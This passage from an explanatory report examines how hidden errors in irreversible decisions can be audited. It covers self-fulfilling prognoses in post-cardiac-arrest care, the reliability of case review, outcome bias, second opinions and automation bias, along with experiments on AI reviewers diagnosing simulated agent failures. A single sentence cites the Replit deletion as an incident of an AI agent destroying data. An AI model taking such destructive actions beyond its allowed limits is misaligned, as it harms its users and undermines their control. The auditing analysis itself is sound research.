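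The timing is also a concern. Half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis took place within 76 hours of the arrest, yet a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up. A patient who is still unconscious on the fourth day can therefore recover. This comparison doesn't prove that doctors withdrew treatment too soon, because many of the patients who died may have been recognisably worse off from the start. Among the German patients covered by *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* (2023), doctors also limited treatment early for about a third of those whose prognosis was indeterminate.

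Patients whose treatment continued despite a bad prognosis provide a more direct test. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and did not have life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome, ranging from no symptoms to moderate disability.

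Some of those 33 had looked hopeless on individual tests. In the first week, the pupils and corneas of five out of 29 did not respond, which doctors treat as a sign of a poor outcome. If their doctors had withdrawn treatment because of that test, all five would probably have died, and the record would have shown five correct predictions. By the end of the second week, only one of the 33 still had this sign.

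Combining tests worked much better. No patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome, but at most 33 patients could have contradicted this rule. Even if the rule wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 5% of patients who go on to recover, a group of 33 would show no errors nearly one time in five. The researchers had also excluded 39 patients because doctors withdrew treatment early. Those patients' test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly, so Goetze and colleagues think it unlikely that self-fulfilling prophecies explain their findings, though they don't rule it out. Their argument relies on the missing-at-random assumption that patients with the same test results have the same prospects whether or not doctors withdraw treatment.

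Doctors at the Charité hospital in Berlin also continued to treat some patients despite poor findings. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* (Doerrfuss, Kowski and colleagues, 2021) reports that these patients left the hospital in a coma or unresponsive, and that long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recovery. This suggests that the hospital's full procedure, which combined several tests and usually waited at least a week, was rarely too pessimistic. Relying on a single test was less safe. Of 18 patients who were off sedation and had almost flat brain activity five to 14 days after the arrest, 17 did badly, but one, a 67-year-old woman, had a favourable outcome.

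In some countries, law, culture or religion rules out withdrawing treatment. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* (2023) notes that this limits the self-fulfilling bias. Some bias may remain, because, as Elmer and colleagues point out, doctors who expect a patient to die may still treat that patient less intensively.

### AI and life-support decisions

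In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI could help settle disputes about whether further treatment is futile, provided that doctors or courts keep the final responsibility. They accept that AI might worsen the problem of self-fulfilling predictions by learning from the results of its own predictions, and suggest giving less weight to outcomes that an earlier prediction influenced. Where data are plentiful, developers could also look for decisions that doctors made without AI, and for patients they treated despite a prediction of a poor outcome.

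Both suggestions require a record of the human step, and they leave a selection problem because the patients whom doctors treat against advice may be unusual. Prince and colleagues add that an AI system should be more accurate than current human judgment before anyone relies on it to withdraw treatment. This standard is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody knows how often the doctors or the AI would have been wrong about patients whose treatment doctors withdrew.

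Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, avoid this problem by predicting doctors' choices. They showed 36 intensive-care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals 25 hypothetical cases each and asked them whether to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial or withdraw it. The resulting system takes a description of a patient and estimates what percentage of these doctors would make each choice. In one example, it estimates that only 9% would choose to continue life support.

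These data have no selective labels, because the researchers saw every doctor's choice. But the system gives no information about whether the patient would recover. Like the kidney-placement model, it will reproduce any undue pessimism among the doctors whose choices it learned from, and a doctor who sees "9%" may take it as independent support for withdrawal. An auditor could still use the system to find doctors who decide very differently from their colleagues, but not to determine which of them is right.

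### What an auditor can recover

In the earlier invented example of 200 patients, doctors might have treated 40 despite the model's advice and seen two recover. The estimated recovery rate would then be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 17%. If the other 160 patients had the same prospects, about eight of them would have died avoidably, although the interval corresponds to anywhere from one to 27.

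Whether the 40 patients resemble the rest depends on why doctors overrode the model. If they did so because they saw a patient's hand move, the 40 had better prospects than the rest and 5% is too high. If they did so because a family objected to withdrawal on religious grounds, the 40 may be much more like the others. A hospital should therefore record the reason for each override at the time, and follow the patient for long enough to see a late recovery.

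If the auditor assumes nothing about the 160, the data still set limits. Let *k* be the share of flagged patients whom doctors treated, and *r* the recovery rate among them. The recovery rate if doctors had treated everyone must then lie between

*kr* and *kr* + (1 − *k*)

Here *k* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.05, so the limits are 1% if none of the 160 would have recovered and 81% if all of them would have. This range is too wide to be very useful, but it does rule out the claim that all 200 were hopeless. If we make the modest assumption that the 40 had prospects at least as good as the other 160, the upper limit falls to 5%, or to about 17% allowing for chance.

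Differences between decision-makers can also help reveal errors that the record hides. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit earlier work by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and others with using disagreement between people to test predictions under selective labels. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 fail to return for trial. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 50 fail to return. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, plus 200 others, then those 200 account for the extra 40 failures. The other 160 returned, so about 80% of the people whom only the strict judge would detain would have come back.

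Comparing the judges works only if they have similar cases and rank defendants in much the same way. It also provides no information about the 100 defendants whom both judges would detain. The comparison is harder in intensive care, because a hospital that withdraws treatment later may also give better care in other ways.

Sometimes an auditor can show that a rule is bad without knowing its error rate. Suppose the outcomes of 90 out of 100 patients of a certain kind are known, and the rule was wrong about 70 of them. The opposite rule would make fewer mistakes, whatever would have happened to the other ten. Liu and colleagues develop this reasoning for rules that affect two groups. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by how similar the two groups' chances of each decision are. For some existing rules, they show how to construct an alternative that is more accurate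 for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They need the missing-at-random and overlap assumptions to locate the best possible trade-offs exactly. They have not yet published applications to real data, and their method can't help with a kind of patient for whom no outcome under treatment is known.

Researchers can remove much of the guesswork by randomising access to the model. No ethics committee would let them randomise the withdrawal of life support itself among patients who might recover. In a cluster-randomised trial, some wards or hospitals get the model and others don't, and researchers compare the outcomes of all their patients. Balcarcel and colleagues discuss this design, and van Amsterdam and colleagues consider it the best test. If the model causes avoidable deaths, more people will die in the places that have it. In the wards without access, researchers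 could also run the model without showing staff its predictions and record what happens to the patients it classes as hopeless.

Such a trial measures the average effect of using the model, so it can't identify the 20 people who died avoidably. It may also take years, by which time the model may be out of date. And it tests only what staff do with the advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot that randomised which employment caseworkers had a tool recommending programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool, so the pilot revealed little about whether its recommendations were good.

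A simpler measure is to make people wait. The protocol for a trial of fever treatment after cardiac arrest, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (2025), forbids doctors to withdraw life support because of a presumed poor outcome until a formal prognosis 72 hours after the patient joins the trial. It allows exceptions, for example for a patient's own earlier instructions. The delay can expose wrong early predictions, because some patients wake up, but it can't reveal errors in the withdrawals that follow.

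### Which errors come to light

A mistaken decision to hold back often comes to light later, but a mistaken irreversible action may never do so. If doctors wrongly continue life support, the patient stays in a coma and the family and staff can see that the treatment has failed, whereas if they wrongly withdraw it, the patient dies as predicted. Similarly, a court finds out when a released defendant disappears, but not when a detained one would have returned.

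Refusing treatment can be an exception to this pattern. It is a way of holding back, but if the patient dies, nobody finds out whether the treatment would have worked. The difference depends on whether the choice leaves the other option open. A surgeon who postpones an operation can usually see how the patient does and operate later, but one who removes a healthy organ because of a wrong prediction can't put it back. A laboratory examination of the organ may at least reveal that mistake, whereas no examination can show whether a patient who died after treatment was withdrawn would have woken up.

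This uneven feedback can distort what people learn from experience. Suppose that 5% of a group of patients would recover with treatment. A doctor who treats 100 of them will see about 95 failures, some after weeks of expensive and distressing care. A doctor who withdraws treatment from 100 will see no failures, although about five of those patients could have lived. Both doctors may come to believe that withdrawal is the safer choice, and a model trained on their records would learn to favor it too.

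## How reliable is case review after the fact?

Some wrong decisions leave traces in the record, such as a misread scan or a nurse's warning that nobody followed up. Reviewers can find these if they recognise them as errors. Medical researchers have tested this for decades by asking doctors to read the records of patients who died and judge whether better care would have saved them. One doctor's judgement of one death is weak evidence. Doctors also judge the same care more harshly when they know the patient came to lasting harm.

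### How a review works

In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) recruited 67 experienced doctors to review 3,400 deaths in England, 100 from each of 34 NHS trusts (organisations that run one or more hospitals). Staff picked the deaths at random and drew replacements for the 5.3% of records they couldn't find.

Many reviews save time by screening cases first. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008) compared eight studies covering 74,485 patient records. In all eight, screeners, mostly nurses, checked each record for warning signs such as an unplanned readmission, and a doctor reviewed only the records they flagged. Some English hospitals now screen deaths in a similar way. In the five trusts covered by *Understanding the factors influencing implementation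 of a new national patient safety policy in England*, a senior clinician generally screens every death and sends the worrying ones to a colleague who usually had no part in the patient's care. Screening finds more errors per hour of a doctor's time, but if the screener wrongly passes a case, nobody looks at it again.

The reviewer then has to work out what the decision-maker knew. Hogan and colleagues' reviewers worked at the hospitals, so they could ask for laboratory results missing from the file. They also read nurses' notes and drug charts as well as the doctors' entries. If someone has since corrected the file behind an AI decision, a reviewer who reads the corrected version may blame the decision-maker for ignoring facts that nobody had.

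A structured form separates distinct questions. Hogan and colleagues' reviewers first recorded whether a problem in care had contributed to the death, and then how likely the death was to have been avoidable. They counted a death as avoidable if they put that likelihood above 50%. The order matters because treatment can kill a patient even when the decision to give it was right. For example, a clot-dissolving drug properly given after a heart attack sometimes causes a fatal brain bleed.

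Reviewers need training in using the form. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting standard, calls for a description of this training and of any test that reviewers had to pass. One of its examples is a one-day, Dutch-style course with practice cases and a manual, followed by a reliability test for the nurse reviewers.

Hogan and colleagues assigned doctors only to trusts they had no previous connection with, and had two doctors review each of 486 deaths. The reviewers also discussed every death that seemed at all avoidable with an expert, which reduced the risk of wrongly faulting good care. But they didn't routinely discuss the deaths that seemed unavoidable, so this step was much better at correcting unfair judgments than at finding missed errors.

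Finally, someone has to pass on what the reviewers learned. The five trusts shared the lessons with the department concerned, the whole organisation or both. Hogan and colleagues think reviews of individual deaths should focus on finding ways to improve care, and their figures on agreement help explain why.

### How often do reviewers agree?

The reviewers judged 123 of the 3,400 deaths avoidable, or 3.6%. To measure agreement, researchers often use a statistic called kappa:

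κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction is important when errors are rare. Two reviewers who each flagged 3.6% of deaths at random would still agree about 93% of the time, because both would pass nearly every death.

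Kappa was 0.45 for the 486 deaths that two doctors reviewed. If each doctor judges 3.6% of deaths avoidable, then when one calls a death avoidable, the other agrees slightly less than half the time. The 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.24 to 0.66, so that share could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. Kappas in the studies that de Vries and colleagues compared ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

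Reviewers agree more readily on whether something went wrong than on whether it could have been prevented. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* describes a Dutch hospital committee that reviewed some of its own cases a second time. The committee's judgments showed good reliability on whether care had caused harm but only fair reliability on whether the harm was preventable. The committee also found more harmful events on the second reading, which suggests that it had missed some the first time.

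In 2001, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the reviewers judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but that only 6% were "probably or definitely preventable". So the share of deaths counted as preventable depends heavily on how sure a reviewer must be to count one.

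*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed these deaths together with 191 British ones. More than one doctor had reviewed many of the American deaths and all of the British ones, so the researchers could separate differences between deaths from differences between reviews. Differences between deaths accounted for only 23% of the variation in the American scores and 27% in the British ones. The rest arose because some reviewers were harsher than others and because reviewers were inconsistent from case to case.

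Averaging several independent reviews helps. If a single review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If a single review has a reliability (*r*) of 0.25, averaging two reviews raises it to 0.40 and averaging 12 raises it to 0.80, the standard Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use for judging a single death. If we treat Hogan and colleagues' kappa of 0.45 as a rough value for *r*, five reviews would be enough, which fits their own estimate of five or more. Few organisations will pay for five reviews of every case, let alone 12.

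Unreliable reviews can also make errors look more common than they are. In the British data, 9.3% of individual reviews called the death probably or definitely preventable. When Manaseki-Holland and colleagues used a statistical model to remove the effects of reviewers' differences and inconsistency, the figure fell below 1%. A few reviewers will call almost any borderline death preventable, and a survey that uses one reviewer per death counts each of those verdicts. A typical reviewer might disagree with most of the verdicts of preventable death in such a survey. This may also partly explain why published estimates differ so much. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) cites figures from 6% to 27% of all hospital deaths.

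The adjusted figure isn't the true rate of preventable deaths either. If most doctors share a mistaken belief, averaging their opinions preserves it. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues argue that nobody has shown that reviewers' percentages match real chances of survival, and suggest asking reviewers how good the care was instead. For a single AI decision, it is also better to ask how well the decision was made, because the record may contain no evidence of what would have happened under the other choice.

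Asking reviewers to settle their differences produces more agreement, but not necessarily better verdicts. In a Canadian study of harm that patients reported after leaving hospital, *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, kappas between pairs of reviewers rose from 0.14–0.33 to 0.62–0.76 after they rated cases again. The reviewers may have noticed things they had missed, or may have given way to each other. An auditor can check which happened by giving the same cases to a second panel that hasn't heard the first panel's conclusions. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues cite earlier work by Hofer and others that found discussion between reviewers did not improve reliability.

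Averages over a large sample of deaths are more dependable than verdicts on individual deaths. In 2015 the British government planned to rank hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) objected in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* that the method was statistically unsuitable. There would be about 14 reviews per trust if the 2,000 were spread over the 141 trusts from which Hogan and colleagues drew their sample. If 3.6% of deaths were avoidable, reviewers would find an average of about half an avoidable death per trust, so a trust's rank would depend largely on luck.

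Changes in review results over time are also hard to interpret. Hogan and colleagues' reviewers judged 5.2% of deaths avoidable in 2009 and 3.0% in 2012/13. Care may have improved, but the researchers had also reworded the question, the patients seemed sicker, and the reviewers may have become less willing to criticise colleagues. Similarly, if a company changes its review form when it updates its AI system and reviewers then find fewer errors, it won't know which change was responsible.

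### Does knowing the outcome change the verdict?

Reviewers show outcome bias if they judge a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even though the information available at the time was the same. *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) tested this on 112 anaesthetists. It used 21 cases in which a patient had been injured, and a second version of each that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each anaesthetist rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, without knowing the purpose of the study.

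Changing the injury in a case from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs of cases.

Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing the effect of irreversibility itself. But AHRQ PSNet (2011), a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, describes the two versions as "mild reversible" and "severe irreversible" injury, so they differed in severity as well as permanence. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the effect came from each. In practice, auditors will often see harm that is both severe and permanent.

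More recent studies have found the same bias in other doctors. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam gave 62 supervisors of trainee GPs six invented cases. In one case, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The trainee's reasoning and mistake are the same in both versions of the case, but the patient recovers on antibiotics in one and gets worse because of a clot in the other.

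The supervisors gave the same work an average of 5.25 out of 10 when the patient had a bad outcome and 6.26 when the outcome was good. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the average grade was a pass only when the outcome was good.

The supervisors' written comments gave little sign that the outcome had influenced them. About 97% of their points concerned the trainee's process, but they found more to criticise in the process when the outcome was bad. So even if reviewers are told to judge the process, and give only reasons about the process, the outcome may still have influenced them. Reflection didn't help either. The supervisors scored each trainee again after writing their comments, and the scores didn't change.

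In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) added a version that didn't reveal the outcome. They sent four emergency cases to 191 Dutch emergency doctors and GPs, and randomly varied whether each doctor learned of a good outcome, a bad outcome or neither. The table shows how many doctors rated the care as adequate. Its quality labels come from an earlier American study.

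| Case | Quality of care | Bad outcome | Outcome hidden | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the fourth case, a headache treated excellently, the outcome made no significant difference. Plaum and colleagues suggest that doctors recognised the bad outcome as rare whether or not it had happened.

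A reviewer who isn't sure how dangerous a set of symptoms was might reasonably learn something from the harm to the patient. But an experienced doctor should rarely learn much from one case. In the abdominal pain case, doctors who didn't know the outcome put the chance of a bad outcome at 15% on average, while those told that the outcome was bad put it at 32%. By the usual rules for updating an estimate, an increase that large would make sense only if the doctors' earlier view had been based on the equivalent of about four patients.

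### Hiding the outcome and mixing the cases

Plaum and colleagues' results suggest that hiding the outcome from reviewers would correct errors in both directions. It would protect doctors who gave good care in the abdominal pain case from blame for bad luck. In the chest pain case, it would stop reviewers from excusing poor care because the patient did well. Three times as many doctors approved of that care when they knew the patient had done well as when they didn't know the outcome.

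Hiding the outcome from a reviewer is often hard. A doctor who reviews hospital deaths, for example, knows that every patient died. Hiding the outcome may be easier when auditing an AI decision, because a log with reliable time stamps can be cut off at the moment of the decision. Someone reviewing Frances Walter's case could read her notes up to day 17 and judge whether payment should stop, without learning that she later spent her savings. After recording a verdict, the reviewer can read the rest of the notes, which the organisation will need when it decides about compensation.

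Cutting the record doesn't help if the choice of cases reveals the outcome. If reviewers receive only complaints and deaths, they will assume that each case ended badly. The auditor should therefore include cases that ended well, or at least cases chosen without regard to how they ended. Plaum and colleagues recommend evaluating cases regardless of outcome for another reason: a review of bad outcomes alone will miss poor care that did no harm.

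Mixing cases with good and bad outcomes isn't enough to prevent outcome bias if reviewers can see the outcomes. Each supervisor in the Rotterdam experiment saw three good outcomes and three bad ones, and the bias still appeared.

The mix should also include some decisions that the auditor already knows to be wrong, for instance because the system received another patient's test results. If reviewers recognise only 12 of 20 such cases, their sensitivity for that kind of error is about 60%. This figure is probably too high, because planted cases may be easier to spot than real errors. But without a test like this, the auditor can't interpret a review that finds no errors.

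### What can a clean sample prove?

Suppose an AI system has made 10,000 irreversible decisions. An auditor picks 300 at random, and the reviewers find no errors. The error rate might still not be zero. If it is *p*, and the reviewers recognise every error, the chance of finding none in 300 cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is at most about 1%, or about 100 wrong decisions among the 10,000.

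If the reviewers' sensitivity is *s*, each case they read reveals an error with probability *sp*, so the limit becomes about 3/(300*s*). At a sensitivity of one half, it is 2%, or about 200 wrong decisions. That sensitivity isn't especially pessimistic for a two-stage review. If screeners forward 70% of the wrong decisions to doctors, and the doctors recognise 70% of those, the review catches 49%.

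Getting the limit down to ten wrong decisions in 10,000 takes much more work. Perfect reviewers would have to read about 2,600 cases without finding an error, and reviewers with a sensitivity of one half would have to read about 5,200. For errors that leave no trace in the record, sensitivity is zero, and reading all 10,000 cases wouldn't reveal them.

A random sample may also miss an error that is concentrated in a small group. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 cases involve a certain rare disease, and the system is wrong about all of them. A sample of 300 has about a one in five chance of including none of these cases. Software can easily fail this way, so an auditor should take extra cases from small groups for which an error would be serious. Each version of the system also needs its own sample.

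When reviewers do find errors, the auditor has to allow for false alarms. If reviewers condemn a share *a* of all decisions, and a share *f* of the right ones, the estimated error rate is

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose reviewers catch half of the wrong decisions, and they condemn 15 of the 300 decisions, or 5%. If they condemn 3% of right decisions, the estimated error rate is 4.3%. If they condemn 5% of right decisions, it is zero. Given how often trained doctors disagree, few auditors will know how often their reviewers condemn right decisions precisely enough to tell these cases apart, unless they have also tested the reviewers on decisions known to be right.

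### Can AI reviewers test their own diagnoses?

AI reviewers could read far more cases than doctors can, but they could also be wrong more often. Judging their accuracy by comparing their verdicts with human ones would be unreliable where human reviewers disagree. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids this problem by checking whether a reviewer's proposed correction works.

Researchers built a simulated back office for an online shop, in which AI agents work out refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. A program checks the final result to the cent. They collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed a task and kept failing it. They gave each run to 13 AI models, told them it had failed, and asked each to choose one step and one action to replace it.

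To test an answer, the researchers restore the simulated office to its exact state before that step by repeating every earlier action and checking that each result matches the original. They then carry out the replacement action and let the same agent continue alone, five times.

An agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck, so the researchers also run a placebo. They restore the office to the same point, repeat the agent's original action, and again let it continue five times. The score, which they call causal repair, is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the old one. The placebo was necessary because agents still succeeded in 27.7% of attempts when the researchers picked a step at random and changed nothing.

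In one run, the agent had paid the right refunds but sent the customer a faulty email. Seven models proposed a corrected email that led to success in all five attempts, compared with one in five with the placebo, and so scored +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of the last refund. All five attempts then failed, although three had succeeded with the original refund, so it scored −60. A plausible diagnosis can therefore make the outcome worse, and someone who reads only the explanation might not notice.

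The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, averaged +51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 63. No difference between any two of the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. There were five failures that no model could repair.

Agreement was a poor guide to success here too. Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often each one chose the same step as most of the others. GPT-6 Astra came first on that measure but eighth on repairs. Like the doctors, an AI reviewer can also be inconsistent. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, its average score fell only from 37.1 to 33.5, but its scores on individual failures differed by an average of 21 points.

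Another experiment tested whether models that explain failures well can also prevent them. Five models watched runs step by step and could replace one action before it took effect. They had to decide without knowing how the run would end, and some runs were heading for success. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when diagnosing 62 failures afterwards but +30.6 when intervening live on the same failures, the lowest live score of the five.

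GPT-6.1 Sol's live interventions tended to come early and usually made the agent read a document or an order, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. When GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed a run after the fact, it knew the run had failed and could aim its correction at the mistake itself. Of the four models tested in both roles, it was the only one with a significant gap between them, so this may be a weakness of one model. But the gap is a good reason not to choose an AI system to block irreversible actions just because it writes good incident reports.

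All these results come from one simulated office, and 41 of the 62 failures come from a single agent. A successful repair also doesn't prove that the reviewer found the original cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a correction at either step may fix the payment.

### Why nobody can replay a patient

Replay works in the simulated office because the office's whole state is stored as data. Researchers can reverse refunds and emails that the agents can't take back, since no real customer has received them. The researchers can also run the same situation ten times and count the successes.

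A company could do something similar after an incident like the Replit deletion, if it had kept a full copy of the system and could simulate everyone outside it. Nobody can do this for a patient, because a medical chart records only a small part of the body's state and doctors can't return the body to an earlier one. Each patient has only one course of illness, so reviewers can't see whether she would have recovered without the treatment.

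An auditor can still rerun the software's part of the decision. In a case like Walter's, the auditor could run the same version of the algorithm on corrected notes and see whether the estimate of 16.6 days changes. If it does, the faulty input affected the estimate, though the medical director might have stopped payment even with a different estimate.

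## When does a mandatory second opinion catch an error?

A second opinion can stop a wrong decision before it takes effect, but only if the second judge doesn't make the same mistake as the first. Two judges have correlated errors if they are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would predict. A mediocre second judge whose errors are independent of the first judge's can be more useful than an excellent one who tends to make the same mistakes.

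### The arithmetic of two judges

Suppose each judge errs with probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. The probability that both err on the same case is

*p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the rate at which both judges would err by chance alone, and the second is the amount that correlation adds. If each judge errs in 10% of cases and *r* is 0, both err in 1% of cases. If *r* is 0.6, both err in 6.4%. So out of every 100 mistakes by the first judge, an independent second judge catches 90 and the correlated one catches 36. An independent judge who erred twice as often, in 20% of cases, would still catch 80.

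Two judges' errors can be correlated even if the judges never speak to each other. Suppose half the cases are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and each judge independently errs in 20% of the hard ones. Each judge's overall error rate is 10%, but both err in 2% of cases, not the 1% expected if their errors were uncorrelated. Shared evidence can make the correlation much stronger. If a laboratory has swapped two patients' samples, a second doctor who reads the same results will probably repeat the first doctor's mistake, and only a new test will expose it.

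Requiring both judges to agree before anyone acts also blocks some justified operations. If each judge wrongly rejects 10% of justified operations and their errors are independent, only 81% of justified operations go ahead. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, 86.4% do. A second judge who tends to copy the first therefore blocks fewer justified operations, but also catches fewer errors.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposed operations are justified, and each judge wrongly blocks 10% of the justified operations and wrongly approves 10% of the unjustified ones. One judge blocks 90 justified operations and lets ten unjustified ones through. Two independent judges who must both approve block 171 and let one through. The second opinion therefore prevents nine unjustified operations and blocks another 81 justified ones, which is worthwhile only if an unjustified operation is more than nine times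 as bad as a blocked justified one. Many organisations block fewer justified operations by sending disagreements to a third judge (arbitration) instead of treating them as refusals.

### Second opinions before surgery

In 1972, a doctor named Eugene McCarthy set up a second-opinion programme for planned surgery in New York. Two years later he reported that the second doctors had not confirmed 18.7% of the recommendations, according to *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a review by the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General. By 1990, 14 states required second opinions for some operations under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The office's *Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs* reports that in the eight states with recent figures, the share of recommendations not confirmed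 ranged from 0.59% in Oregon to 10.6% in Michigan and averaged 4.9%.

These figures measure disagreement, and nobody established which doctor was right. A low rate might mean that surgeons proposed few unnecessary operations or that second doctors were reluctant to contradict them. Oregon required a second opinion for every planned inpatient operation, presumably including many that no doctor would dispute. Oregon and two other states with low rates also refused to pay for an operation if the second doctor disagreed, and some doctors may hesitate to say no when their opinion decides whether the state pays. In Massachusetts, Michigan and Washington, patients could still have the operation after the second doctor disagreed, and about half did.

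States also differed in how much they protected the second doctor's independence. Seven barred that doctor from performing the operation, because a surgeon who would be paid for the operation has a reason to agree that it is necessary. Eleven restricted business ties between the two doctors. Missouri and Tennessee had neither rule.

A second opinion can also work without anyone overturning a decision. An evaluation of the Massachusetts programme found that it cut operations by 20%. The HHS Office of Inspector General attributes this to a "sentinel effect", in which doctors recommend less surgery when they know that a colleague will check. But the office considered the later evidence inconclusive, and Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) found that every study they reviewed on such programmes had at least one serious weakness, such as lacking a proper control group.

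The best evidence for the sentinel effect comes from *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections* (Althabe, Belizan and colleagues, 2004), a trial in 34 Latin American hospitals. Half the hospitals required doctors to consult a colleague of equal or higher rank before any non-emergency caesarean. The colleague applied written guidelines and discussed the case with the first doctor, who made the final decision. *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections* (London) reports that the colleague agreed 96% of the time and that the consultation changed only 2% of decisions. Yet the rate of non-emergency caesareans fell by 7% relative to the other hospitals, with no measurable harm to mothers or babies.

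Changing 2% of decisions can't directly account for a 7% fall, so doctors had probably become more careful about proposing the operation. An auditor who counted only overturned decisions would have missed most of the benefit. It's unclear whether an AI system would respond to review this way, though the people who choose its decision threshold might.

### Should the second reader see the first opinion?

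Second opinions are easier to evaluate in breast screening than in surgery, because follow-up shows which women had cancer. Two readers look at each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. A recall is unpleasant, but a missed cancer can be fatal, so some programmes recall a woman if either reader asks for it.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports what a second reader adds when they can't see the first reader's decision. In 99,013 screenings, the first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found another 82. The second readers also recalled 530 more women who did not have cancer, or about six for each extra cancer found.

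*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women in England to compare second readers who knew the first reader's decision with those who were blinded to it. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader had recalled her, a blinded second reader also recalled her 69.8% of the time and an unblinded one 74.7%. If the first reader had not recalled her, blinding made no difference to the second reader's decision. Knowing the first reader's decision therefore seems to have influenced second readers only when that decision was to recall. If they agreed with a mistaken recall, the case could bypass the arbitration meant to catch the error.

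Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in how many cancers blinded and unblinded reading detected. Recalls were slightly lower with blinded reading, but first readers also recalled fewer women at the centres that used it, and they made their decisions before the second reader had made one. At least part of the difference must therefore come from the centres. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which blinded pairs found 83% of cancers and unblinded pairs found 76%. That programme did not use arbitration, so each reader's independence mattered more. It also did more biopsies on healthy women when readers were blinded, as expected from the arithmetic.

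### When a person checks an AI system

A person who reviews an AI system's output usually sees it before forming their own view, and may accept it without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists scored 82.3% and 45.5%. Some of the gap may exist because right suggestions helped the radiologists, but a reviewer who misses more than half of the wrong suggestions is a weak safeguard.

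*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals who were less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that showing them the AI system's reasons doesn't reliably help and sometimes makes them trust wrong advice more. These findings are worrying for irreversible decisions such as withdrawing life support, where checking is often very hard.

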